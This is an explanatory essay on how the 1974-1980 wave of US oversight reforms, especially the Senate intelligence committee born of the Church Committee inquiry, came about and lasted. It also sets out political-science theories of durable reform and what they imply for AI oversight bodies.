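# How short periods of reform create lasting oversight institutions, and what this implies for AI

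## What counts as a lasting oversight institution, and what was built between 1974 and 1980

An oversight institution is a standing body with the duty, and some power, to examine what another organisation does. Legislative committees, special courts, audit offices and regulators can all qualify. An unusual number of those in the United States date from 1974 to 1980. In those years Congress set up its own budget office, a commission on research with human subjects, two committees to watch the intelligence agencies and a court to rule on intelligence wiretaps. It also placed inspectors general inside government departments and wrote a procedure for appointing independent prosecutors. Most of these bodies still operate.

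A reform wave is a period of a few years in which legislators propose and create several such bodies in response to the same pressures. The wave of the 1970s raises the questions of what conditions made some of its bodies last while others disappeared, and whether those conditions hold for artificial intelligence (AI). Members of Congress were debating new AI committees and regulators in late 2026.

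### The setting: Vietnam and Watergate

Pressure for reform had built up over several years during the Vietnam War. In 1970 a former intelligence officer revealed that the US Army was running a secret surveillance programme at home. Senate investigators then found that army agents had posed as anti-war protesters and spied on members of Congress, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). In June 1972 burglars working for President Richard Nixon's reelection campaign, several of them former employees of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), broke into the Watergate complex in Washington. A special Senate committee concluded that the administration had used the CIA to block the FBI's inquiry into the administration's crimes, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. That December the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had violated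 its charter by spying on domestic activists, which led to the Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee. The pressure also had causes other than spying. Nixon had refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, and in 1972 the press had exposed a federal study in Tuskegee, Alabama, whose doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Nixon signed the first two reform statutes, on the budget and on medical research, four weeks before he left office.

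### How a legislature watches an executive

The US Constitution does not mention oversight. Congress and the courts infer it from the power to legislate, since a body that makes laws needs to know how officials carry them out. After a military defeat in 1791, a House committee asked the administration for papers and testimony. President Washington decided to cooperate but reserved a right to withhold papers whose release would harm the public. Presidents still both cooperate with congressional inquiries and claim a right to withhold papers. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) dates the first explicit recognition of oversight in public law to the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which required standing committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies within their jurisdiction.

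Committees learn mostly through informal contact. Their staff telephone officials, ask for briefings and receive documents that agencies hand over voluntarily. At public hearings, witnesses often testify under oath. They may refuse to incriminate themselves, but they have no right to cross-examine others or present their own evidence, because a hearing is not a trial. Some committees can also take depositions, which are sworn private interviews, usually conducted by staff lawyers, that let the committee test a witness's account before a televised hearing.

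When requests fail, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents. Standing committees in both chambers have this power under chamber rules. A select committee, which a chamber sets up for a special purpose, has it only if the chamber grants it. A committee also cannot compel answers outside its jurisdiction. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a committee with authority over "lobbying activities" could not compel answers from a publisher who had tried only to sway public opinion. The wording of a committee's founding resolution can therefore affect whether it can compel a witness to answer years later.

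A congressional subpoena is weaker against the executive branch than it looks. Defying one is a crime under an 1857 statute, punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the President. The Congressional Research Service concludes that an official who refuses at the sitting President's direction faces no credible threat of prosecution. A chamber of Congress can instead sue for a court order. In practice, much depends on bargaining. During an investigation of the White House Travel Office in the 1990s, Congress received the contested documents on the day the House was due to vote on holding the White House counsel in contempt.

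Congress can bargain with agencies because it controls other things they want. Officials can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and the yearly appropriations bills can forbid particular uses of it. Many programmes also need periodic reauthorisation, which gives committees a date by which an agency has to explain itself. The Senate can question, delay or reject nominees. Congress can also pass statutes that create, reorganise or abolish agencies, or that place permanent overseers inside them, as it did with inspectors general.

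In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided congressional oversight into "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In a fire alarm system, it writes rules that let citizens, interest groups and journalists detect violations and call for help. Fire alarms take less effort from Congress and often cover more of an agency's work, but they depend on outsiders being able to notice a violation. The targets of a secret wiretap or the subjects of a deceptive medical study usually cannot, so in those fields a legislature has to patrol or appoint somebody to do it.

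### Resolution, statute and executive order

American oversight bodies rest on one of three legal foundations, and each comes apart in its own way.

A simple resolution needs a majority in one chamber and no signature from the President. Each chamber usually creates its committees this way and can abolish them with another resolution. The House of Representatives adopts its rules again at the start of each two-year Congress, so a House committee also depends on renewal then, whereas the Senate's rules carry over. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that legislative acts altering the rights and duties of people outside Congress must pass both chambers and go to the President. A simple resolution can therefore create a committee that investigates, publicises and recommends, but it cannot require the FBI to obtain a warrant.

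Passing or repealing a statute takes both chambers of Congress and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A body founded by statute is therefore hard to abolish openly, but it can be stopped more quietly. Congress can leave the law in place and withhold the money, and a President can leave seats empty. Some statutes also contain a sunset clause, under which a law or power expires unless Congress renews it, so opponents need only prevent a vote. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, was due to expire on 20 April 2026. By 28 July, the Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton confirmed as Trump's new director of national intelligence* (2026) described a record-long lapse in the government's surveillance powers.

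A President can issue or revoke an executive order alone. After the intelligence scandals, the executive branch issued Executive Order 12036, which set new guidelines for intelligence work. The order took effect in 1978, and the Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities* records its end in 1981, when the next President replaced it.

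### The bodies of the wave

| Body | Created | Legal form | Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 12 July 1974 | Statute | Gives Congress its own budget forecasts and cost estimates | Active |
| National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects | 12 July 1974 | Statute, for a limited term | Recommended ethical rules for research on people | Ended in 1978 |
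| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | 19 May 1976 | Senate resolution | Oversees the intelligence agencies | Active |
| House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | 14 July 1977 | House resolution | Oversees the intelligence agencies | Active |
| Inspectors general | 12 October 1978 | Statute | Audit and investigate departments from inside | Active |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISA Court) | 25 October 1978 | Statute | Rules on government requests for intelligence surveillance | Active |
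| Independent counsel | 26 October 1978 | Statute with a sunset clause | Investigated senior officials | Lapsed in 1999 |

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, the last major statute of the wave, required the agencies to keep the two intelligence committees fully and routinely informed, according to the Capitol Visitor Center. It created no new body, but it gave committees founded by resolution a statutory right to information.

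Two entries only loosely fit the definition of an oversight institution. The Congressional Budget Office doesn't investigate anyone, but it belongs here because it ended Congress's dependence on the President's figures. The National Commission was meant to be temporary and closed when it finished its work. Its closure doesn't make it a failure, because its recommendations passed into federal rules for institutional review boards (IRBs), the local committees that must approve research on human subjects before it begins.

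Legal form does not distinguish the institutions that lasted from those that did not. The two intelligence committees have a weaker legal basis than the bodies founded by statute, since a majority of one chamber could abolish either of them, yet both have lasted about half a century. The independent counsel was established by statute and no longer exists.

"Active" in the table means that the body was recently doing its ordinary work. The Senate committee held a confirmation hearing for the new director of national intelligence on 15 July 2026 (Defense One, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*, 2026). In 2025 the House renewed its intelligence chair's authority to order depositions. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of unlawfully withholding a FISA Court ruling against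 it. If this is true, the court is still willing to rule against the government, although the public cannot read the ruling.

### Three senses of durability

An oversight body is durable if it still exists, keeps its powers, and uses them. A list of surviving agencies doesn't show which ones still have their powers and use them.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a clear case. Younger than the bodies in the table, it was set up after the attacks of September 2001 to check whether counterterrorism programmes respect civil liberties, and its members can review classified material. A full board has five members and needs three for a quorum. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. A federal judge declared two of the removals void in May (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight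 body*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit suspended that decision on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The dispute concerns removal protection, a legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes, which the board's statute does not spell out. The case was still unresolved in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) warned that it could affect other agencies too.

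The board exists, with a budget, a staff and a website. Its statutory powers are unchanged on paper, but nobody can exercise most of them. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board cannot conduct business at board level without a quorum.

It is harder to judge whether the board uses what remains. The staff still publish reports, under a policy the full board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. An April 2026 report largely praised Section 702 and suggested that the FBI might now be searching the data for Americans' information too rarely, which is an odd worry for a body with this history. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who dismissed the report as one member's opinion. The critics have a point about independence, but not all of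 the staff's work favours the agencies. A later report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to steer resources. The board can no longer adopt findings as a board after members of both parties have argued over them.

A loss of this kind can be reversed without changing the law. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance rules, lost its quorum on 1 May 2025. It could no longer hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, as Garrett (2025) explained for Congress, although the law stayed in force. Staff kept reviewing candidates' reports and accepting complaints, according to *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026). On 7 December 2026 the Senate was about to vote on nominees, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares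 to Vote*, expected the quorum to return. A count of surviving agencies would not show these nineteen months without enforcement.

### What the evidence can show

Case histories can establish who blocked a reform, what changed and in what order. They cannot show that the change would have failed without any one of its causes. Official histories also need to be read with care. The Senate Historical Office, which is part of the Senate, calls the founding of the Senate's own committee "the triumph of a generation of reformers". Failed reforms from the same years are a useful check, because a condition also present in the failures cannot be enough to explain the successes. Statistics covering hundreds of agencies can show which features are associated with long life, but they mostly measure the first sense of durability and provide little evidence about the third. Theories of policy change suggest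 what to look for, but almost any success can be made to fit one of them afterwards. The record of what the surviving bodies have done is the most direct evidence of their worth, but it is incomplete where the work is secret, because the overseers and the agencies together decide how much outsiders see. AI oversight bodies have had little time to show whether they will last. One founded in 2023 has had three years in which to fail, while the independent counsel statute took more than twenty years to fail.

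## Theories of when reform becomes possible and why it lasts

Political scientists have mostly studied why reforms pass and why they last as separate problems. Some ask why a legislature acts on a problem after ignoring it for years, while others ask why later legislators and presidents, who may want something else, leave the result alone. A lasting oversight institution has to be enacted and then survive after the public has lost interest, when the officials it watches will still be in office.

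### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window, a limited time in which a change that has long failed can pass, in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. The book draws on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide. The interviews took place during the years of the reform wave, but they covered health and transport policy in Washington, so the theory does not draw on the intelligence cases.

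Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem because a statistic worsens, a disaster happens or they receive complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists on committee staffs, in agencies and at universities circulate proposals for years and drop those that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised groups. A window for reform opens when something changes in the problem or politics stream. A person Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur then has to attach a finished proposal to the problem and persuade the people with the power to pass it.

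Reformers need a proposal before attention arrives. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often shifts to another problem before anybody can work out options from scratch, and that most windows for reform close before anyone uses them. The definition of the problem also stays open for a while. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Watergate could be seen as a problem of campaign money, presidential power or the CIA, and reformers with proposals on each of these could use it to make their case.

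Kingdon also described spillovers, in which a victory in one field makes a similar victory in a neighbouring field easier because it sets a precedent and leaves a winning coalition behind. If this is right, reforms should come in clusters, and later ones should borrow from earlier ones. Kingdon's theory also predicts that successful proposals will predate the scandals that helped them pass. Researchers can test both predictions using archives.

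The usual complaint about Kingdon's policy windows is that analysts recognise them only afterwards. They can infer from a law's passage that there was a problem, a proposal and enough willing politicians, so the window was open, and explain any failure by saying that the window was shut or somebody missed it. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, uses Kingdon's approach but makes a related criticism, that its concepts are flexible enough to apply in most contexts and most scholars apply them superficially. Kingdon's defenders can point to windows with dates, such as the expiry of a law or the arrival of a new president, which anyone can see coming. For all other windows, analysts can answer the complaint only by naming the signs of an open window before they know the outcome. They also need such signs to support the claim that most windows close unused, because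 they can't count unused windows if success is the only way to identify one.

Kingdon's theory has a second gap, which matters more for Congress. It was meant to explain which subjects officials take seriously, but a subject can get that far and still not lead to a new policy. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) still treats this kind of failure as a separate puzzle. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım ask which institutions shape the three streams, a question that got little attention in Kingdon's study of American cases. In Congress, part of the answer is procedure. Committee chairs and party leaders decide what reaches a vote, and most bills in the Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, which usually means some from the minority party. "Political will" is therefore too vague to test as an explanation unless the writer specifies whose will is meant.

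### Public attention and sudden events

Anthony Downs had described the public's side of this process in a 1972 article about environmental concern, as a cycle of attention with five stages. At first, experts know about a problem that the public ignores. An event then alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and that some of them profit from the problem. Interest then declines, and the issue finally settles at a low level of attention, though usually a higher one than before. A reformer who accepts this account will try to establish an institution in law before the public realises the cost. Downs also thought that institutions founded while the public was enthusiastic tended to survive after interest declined.

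Downs relied on impressions rather than counts, and left it unclear whether the government acts before or after people realise the costs. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, replied that the order matters greatly. If the government acts first, the surge of interest leaves behind agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct". They coded 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Justice peaked with 44 per cent of its events in the 1970s, which in their data run to mid-1982.

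In five policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, Peters and Hogwood found on average 66 per cent more activity after the peak than before it. Governments also replaced organisations more often than they abolished them outright. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of events in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. The before-and-after comparison has a short baseline, since the period before the peak covers only 1933 to 1939 for defence and international affairs. Changes to organisations are also poor evidence that anyone uses the powers those organisations hold.

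Thomas Birkland studied the shocks that set off such surges. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. Officials and industry therefore lose the head start they normally have in deciding how to present a failure. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed the dominant issues in their field. Organised groups then often tried to expand the issue or contain it. The outcome varied with the kind of event and who was already active in the field.

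Many disasters change nothing, so the theory of focusing events faces the same charge of hindsight as Kingdon's. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later overview, accepts that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields. But Birkland defines a focusing event by the event itself, not by the response to it, so a researcher can list the events first and then look for responses.

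Secret abuse fits the definition poorly because the harm builds up over years and the public notices nothing until somebody publishes documents. The disclosure is then the sudden event, and its effect depends on how much the documents prove.

### Procedures that bind, and agencies built to fail

Legislators who pass a reform have to worry that the officials who carry it out will not share their aims. In 1987, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast gave an influential account of how legislators guard against this. When a coalition in Congress hands a task to an agency, the agency's staff know more about the task than Congress does and may drift from what the coalition wanted. Correcting them later would take a new majority and often the President's signature, so the coalition writes procedures in advance that set whom the agency must notify, who may take part, what evidence it needs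 and who can sue. These rules give the groups that the coalition favours early warning and a place in the decision, so the agency continues to face roughly the same pressures that Congress faced when it passed the law. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast call this "stacking the deck". In *The Political Economy of Law*, written under the joint name McNollgast, they later surveyed work that treats lawmaking as a sequential game, in which each player anticipates the next player's likely response.

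If a statute's procedures give an advantage to the groups it favours, the agency's decisions should favour those groups even when Congress does nothing further. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested this on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays to doctors. The agency had to invite public comments on its plans, and it responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was meant to help. The article acknowledges that Congress may have influenced the agency by other means. The theory's defenders can add that anyone may respond to an invitation to comment, so this procedure gives the favoured groups only a weak advantage. A rule that forbids wiretaps without a judge's order leaves officials much less discretion.

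Terry Moe objected that, in the theory, the winners write the whole statute. Passing a law usually takes compromise, so opponents who cannot stop an agency can still bargain over its design, and they have every reason to ask for divided authority, slow procedures and easy appeals. In 1970, for example, Congress gave the enforcement of workplace safety to the Labor Department but gave appeals to a separate commission. The winners also expect to lose power one day, so they protect the agency from future opponents with detailed rules, which make it clumsy even while its supporters are in power.

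After an agency is founded, "the winning group must constantly be ready to defend its agency from attack," Moe wrote, as quoted in a set of graduate students' notes, Wikisum's *Moe*. Presidents also try to align the agency with their own priorities. Moe's theory therefore predicts that an agency will fail where its opponents shaped the founding text, and historians can look up who asked for each clause.

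Moe's account explains weak agencies better than strong ones. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* argues that Moe and the deck-stacking school both leave out important variation in what a policy's creators have to weigh. For instance, a party that expects to win the next election has little reason to impose limits on the next government, because it would probably be limiting itself. *Crisis in Bureaucracy*, on the founding of the Department of Homeland Security, extends these theories to laws passed in a crisis and to the uncertainty of large reorganisations. If nobody knows how a new structure will work, opponents may not know which clause would cripple it. They may also hesitate to ask for one publicly, though a dull procedural amendment attracts less notice than a vote against the bill.

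### Reforms that create their own defenders

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms through the years after enactment. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and leads people to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation did both. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines built hubs and bought aircraft for a competitive market. Few companies then had much to gain from a return to regulation. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but Congress later granted new ones. The act had left it free to do so and had given no organised group a strong reason to object.

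The theory can become circular, since any policy that survives long enough will acquire defenders. Researchers can avoid this by looking for investments that people made before the first serious attack on the policy. Defenders may also protect a policy without expanding it. Patashnik and Zelizer describe President Lyndon Johnson's confidence that older people would mobilise to protect Medicare. Beneficiaries did defend what they had, and the programme has been a great political success, but it did not bring the expansion to other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for.

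The people an oversight body protects are unlikely to defend it, because they rarely learn of the protection, as when a judge refuses a wiretap on them. Its likelier defenders are people whose work depends on it, such as legislators with jurisdiction over the subject and lawyers who specialise in it. The organisation it oversees may also defend it, because outside approval is useful when something goes wrong.

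### Inspection and complaint

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argue in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that Congress prefers responding to alarms set off by outsiders to conducting routine patrols, and that critics mistook this preference for neglect of oversight. On patrol, legislators spend hours examining conduct that nobody objects to, and may still miss violations that people care about. If they wait for complaints, they deal only with violations that matter to a voter or a group, and they earn credit for fixing them. The theory therefore predicts few patrols and many rules that help people complain, and it treats both as a sensible use of legislators' time.

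Critics worried that legislators who depend on better-informed people will believe whatever suits those people. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, addressed the dispute over whether delegating power amounts to giving it away by asking when legislators can learn from others. They concluded that a complaint is more believable if the person making it shares the legislator's interests or would be penalized for a false alarm. The division of oversight into two types may also be too simple. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, used new data to show that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

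People can't complain about conduct that is kept secret from them, so overseers have to inspect it themselves, and they need something small enough to examine. They can approve or reject a single wiretap application, but "the FBI's behaviour" is too large to judge that way. This is the reason to look for a unit of review, the thing that an organisation submits for approval or inspection.

### What a successor government inherits

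All the theories of why reform lasts assume that people with different aims will eventually take over. Stix (2021) argued in *Foundations for the Future* that new AI institutions are hard to change once they exist and that early choices will constrain later ones. The experience of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board suggests that an institution can still be weakened while its statute stays the same, since three dismissals stopped most of the board's work.

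Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, formally models the problem of inheritance. The model covers AI that governments use in their own administration and the procedures that check whether that AI complies with the law. It does not include regulators of AI companies, so it applies to them only by analogy.

The model has three stages. Safeguards, such as separation of duties and rights of appeal, are in place at the start and change slowly. Institutions under pressure to modernise then choose how much official business to send through AI-assisted review (its scale, *x*) and how standardised to make that review (its codification, *s*). In the last stage a new executive takes over, which is autocratic with some fixed probability. An autocrat can break the rules openly, or can redraft a legally doubtful action until it passes the inherited review. Peterson writes the probability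 that the redrafting works at least once as

1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*)).

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without any standardised system, and η is smaller when safeguards are stronger. Scale gives the autocrat more places to try, and codification lets them reuse each lesson elsewhere. Peterson gives no measured values, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. If μ₀ is 0.1 and η is 1, increasing both *x* and *s* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the probability from about 30 to 60 per cent.

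Codification also has a benefit, because records deter open abuse. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks with each round of standardisation, so beyond some point further codification can help insiders more than overseers. Peterson separates the two effects in an appendix, where better records for overseers always reduce the risk and more predictable approval criteria for insiders always increase it. Peterson concedes that clear rules may also narrow the grey area in which doubtful actions go unnoticed, and that if they narrow it fast enough, there may be no point at which codification starts to favour insiders.

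The claim that governments only partly roll back crisis measures comes from an extension of the model. In it, a period of high pressure has left a large, standardised system, and a democratic government decides how much of it to undo. Peterson treats the scale and the audit records as fixed, so the government can reduce only the standardisation. In the invented example, the government would have to cut *s* from 0.9 to about 0.46 to get the risk below 40 per cent. If it stopped at 0.7, the risk would still be 52 per cent. Peterson proves that the government will stop too early if two conditions hold. The benefits of the first step of repair must outweigh its drawbacks, and at the point where the system would become safe, the drawbacks of a further step must outweigh any benefit it could bring.

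The proof is valid, but those conditions come close to assuming the result, and Peterson has no data on how often they hold. The model also doesn't predict that oversight created in a crisis will survive. In the model, a danger persists, and the audit records persist because Peterson holds them fixed. Two ideas do apply to oversight bodies. Large routines are hard to remove once installed, whether they do good or harm, and a reviewer who always applies the same predictable test also teaches people how to pass it.

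### Seven candidate conditions

The theories suggest seven conditions that might distinguish oversight institutions that last from those that don't. Each condition needs a test that an observer could apply without knowing whether the institution lasted. Otherwise, the criticism that Kingdon's theory relies on hindsight would apply to the whole list.

| Condition | Main source | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
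| Documented harm | Kingdon, Birkland | Before the vote, official records or sworn testimony in public show what happened and to whom |
| A proposal prepared earlier | Kingdon | A bill or report containing the main design is older than the scandal |
| Leaders of both parties who control procedure | The gap in Kingdon's theory | Leaders or committee chairs bring the measure to a vote, and senior members of both parties support it |
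| Acceptance by the executive | Moe | The President does not fight the measure, and agencies start to supply what it requires |
| A legal form and source of leverage | McCubbins, Noll and Weingast | The body can withhold something that the watched organisation needs, such as money or permission |
| A unit of review that outsiders can inspect | McCubbins and Schwartz | Somebody outside the organisation can obtain a single item and judge it against a written standard |
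| A constituency that will defend the body | Patashnik, Moe | Identifiable people have invested money or careers in the body before the first serious attack |

Documented harm, a prepared proposal, willing leaders and an accepting executive should matter most for founding an oversight body. Whether the body then keeps and uses its powers should depend more on leverage, a unit it can inspect and a constituency. Legal form is in the same row of the table as leverage because form alone does not explain why other bodies from the 1970s survived and the independent counsel did not.

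Some of the tests are easier to pass than they look. A President's signature is weak evidence of acceptance, since nearly every statute has one and a committee founded by resolution doesn't need one. The flow of documents afterwards is better evidence. A young body's constituency is hard to measure because the body may not yet have faced an attack. Seven conditions that are each present or absent can also combine in 128 ways. The reform wave included far fewer bodies than that, so the cases can rule out a condition more easily than they can prove one.

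The conditions may also work against each other. Support from both parties helps a measure pass and makes the next majority less likely to repeal it. If Moe is right, though, reformers often win that support by accepting clauses that weaken the body, and a bill may face no opposition because its targets have already made it harmless.

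## How the US Senate moved from a newspaper exposure to a permanent intelligence committee

The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee on 19 May 1976, seventeen months after a newspaper exposed illegal spying by the CIA. In 1953, Mike Mansfield, a Democrat from Montana, had first proposed a committee to oversee the CIA, but the Senate rejected that and similar proposals for two decades.

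### Mansfield and the committee chairmen

When Mansfield entered the Senate, two subcommittees oversaw the CIA, one under the Armed Services Committee and one under Appropriations. They rarely met. Usually only the chairman and the CIA director attended, and nobody kept a record, according to the Senate Historical Office. A 1949 act, which Mansfield had supported in the House, exempted the agency from disclosing its staff, budget and operations. Mansfield still thought the CIA needed secrecy, but warned that secrecy which became sacrosanct "invites abuse".

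His 1953 resolution proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate. Leverett Saltonstall, the Republican who chaired Armed Services, had helped design the existing arrangement and let the resolution die without a vote. He did the same in 1954. Chairmen held their posts by seniority and decided what their committees considered, so a first-term senator had little hope of advancing a proposal that a chairman opposed.

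In 1955, after the Democrats had won a majority, Mansfield tried again, this time through the Rules Committee, of which he was a member. His proposal had more than thirty cosponsors from both parties. A commission on government organisation under former President Herbert Hoover also recommended a permanent watchdog for intelligence. The Rules Committee approved the measure in February 1956. President Eisenhower opposed it, but Republican senators declared their general support anyway, and observers expected it to pass easily. On 11 April it lost by 27 votes to 59. The Senate Historical Office counts ten cosponsors who voted against the measure, while *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Kaiser, 1978) puts the number at twelve.

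The senior chairmen had united against Mansfield's proposal. Carl Hayden of Appropriations said that Congress had always been told what it needed to know. Richard Russell, by then chairman of Armed Services, did not trust his colleagues to keep secrets. Mansfield's original version reserved all twelve seats for members of the existing intelligence subcommittees, six from each chamber. So the chairmen could have kept their places, but they would have had to share what they knew with more people.

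Russell defeated a stronger proposal in 1966. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted a nine-member intelligence committee with three seats for his own members, and Foreign Relations approved it by 14 votes to 5. On the Senate floor, Russell raised a point of order, a formal objection that a measure breaks the chamber's rules. He argued that intelligence belonged to his own committee, Armed Services. The Senate agreed by 61 to 28 and sent the resolution to Armed Services, which did nothing with it. The support of Mansfield, who had been majority leader for five years, was not enough. Russell's subcommittee did afterwards invite three senior members of Foreign Relations to its CIA briefings, which answered part of the complaint but gave Foreign Relations no formal power.

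A 1971 bill would have required the CIA to share its intelligence with four committees. It also died in the Armed Services Committee, after the CIA submitted a report opposing it.

Intelligence reform was gaining ground in Congress before the *New York Times* story. In December 1974, two weeks before the story appeared, Senator Edmund Muskie opened hearings on four new proposals, prompted by Watergate. He counted more than 150 bills introduced over 25 years to strengthen intelligence oversight, none of which had become law. Both chambers also passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment that month, before the story. The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on covert operations abroad unless the President found each one important to national security and reported it to several committees of Congress.

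### The exposure and the President's commission

Seymour Hersh reported on 22 December 1974 that the CIA had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans, although its charter restricted it to work overseas. He also described break-ins, wiretaps and mail opening going back to the 1950s. On 4 January 1975, President Gerald Ford set up a commission of inquiry under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller. Rick Perlstein recalls in *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*, published in The Nation, that a *New York Times* editorial compared this to "having the Mafia audited by its own accountants".

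The Rockefeller Commission, which critics had expected to shield the CIA, reported in June 1975 that the great majority of the agency's domestic activities had been lawful. But it also found congressional oversight inadequate and advised Ford to recommend a joint committee on intelligence, much like the one Mansfield had asked for in 1953.

On 27 January 1975, senators voted 82–4 to hold their own inquiry into the intelligence agencies. (Kaiser gives 88–4, but other accounts agree on 82.) Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican who had served on the Watergate committee, spoke of his "shuddering fear" that the CIA was out of control. Even Barry Goldwater, one of the agencies' firmest defenders, accepted an investigation. The vote was easier than the one in 1956 because the new select committee was temporary. John Stennis, Russell's successor at Armed Services, opposed it, but it would not permanently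 take jurisdiction from his committee.

### How the Church Committee worked

Senate leaders could choose the members of a select committee without regard to seniority. Their first choice for chairman, Philip Hart of Michigan, had cancer. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat who had served in army intelligence, lobbied for the post and got it, according to *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (Langston, 2015). The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans. Two of the Republicans, Goldwater and the vice-chairman, John Tower, also sat on the Armed Services Committee, so the old system had defenders inside the inquiry.

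The Senate gave the committee twelve months and later extended this to sixteen. The committee hired about 150 staff, who served members of both parties. According to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee*, the staff interviewed some 800 people, and the committee held 126 full meetings and 40 subcommittee hearings. *Church Committee Created*, a short Senate history, reports that the investigators reviewed more than 100,000 documents.

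The committee had to bargain for secret documents. Church and Tower met Ford on 5 March 1975. Church promised that the inquiry would not dismantle the agencies or endanger their agents, and Ford promised to cooperate. The political scientist Frank Smist, who interviewed members and staff, still described the relationship as adversarial. Townley (2018) draws on Smist's work in *Spies, Civil Liberties, and the Senate* to report that the White House slowed the inquiry and influenced what it studied next by deciding when to release papers and witnesses. Langston is more impressed by how much Ford handed over, and attributes this to fear that the committee would take a refusal to court, where judges might have settled how far Congress could compel testimony from serving officials and from Nixon. These accounts are compatible, because a White House that feared losing in court had reason to hand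 over documents, but also to do so slowly.

The committee worked mostly in private until the autumn of 1975. It first investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. Public hearings began in September with one on the CIA's stock of poisons, at which Church held up a dart gun for the cameras. Later hearings covered the tax authorities, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI.

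Much of what the committee found concerned Americans who had broken no law. Telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of telegrams entering and leaving the country. The NSA had also monitored the communications of people on a watch list that included Church, Baker and a third member of the committee, Walter Mondale. The CIA had tested LSD on people without their knowledge and had opened more than 215,000 pieces of mail in New York City alone. The FBI had tried to drive Martin Luther King Jr. to suicide. Frederick Schwarz, the committee's chief counsel, told the Harvard Gazette that the FBI's conduct surprised him most. He also said that every president since Franklin Roosevelt had misused the agencies, not just Nixon, as people had expected. Because neither party had to accept sole blame, it was easier for both to support reform.

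Loch Johnson, a political scientist who was Church's assistant during the inquiry, later used its findings to argue against the theory that Congress controls agencies through the terms it sets when it creates them. *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (Johnson, 2004) argues that weak review by legislators had allowed a dangerous erosion of civil liberties. The objection is a good one for secret agencies, because the CIA opened Americans' letters even though its founding statute denied it police powers at home.

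Publishing the findings caused a second dispute with the White House. In October 1975 Ford urged the committee to suppress its interim report on assassinations, and the administration also wanted officials' names removed. Mondale told a closed session of the Senate that complying would give the executive a new power over Congress. The committee published the report with the names. Smist thought releasing everything in one report was a poor use of the press, because journalists could not absorb so much at once and several public hearings would have held their interest for longer.

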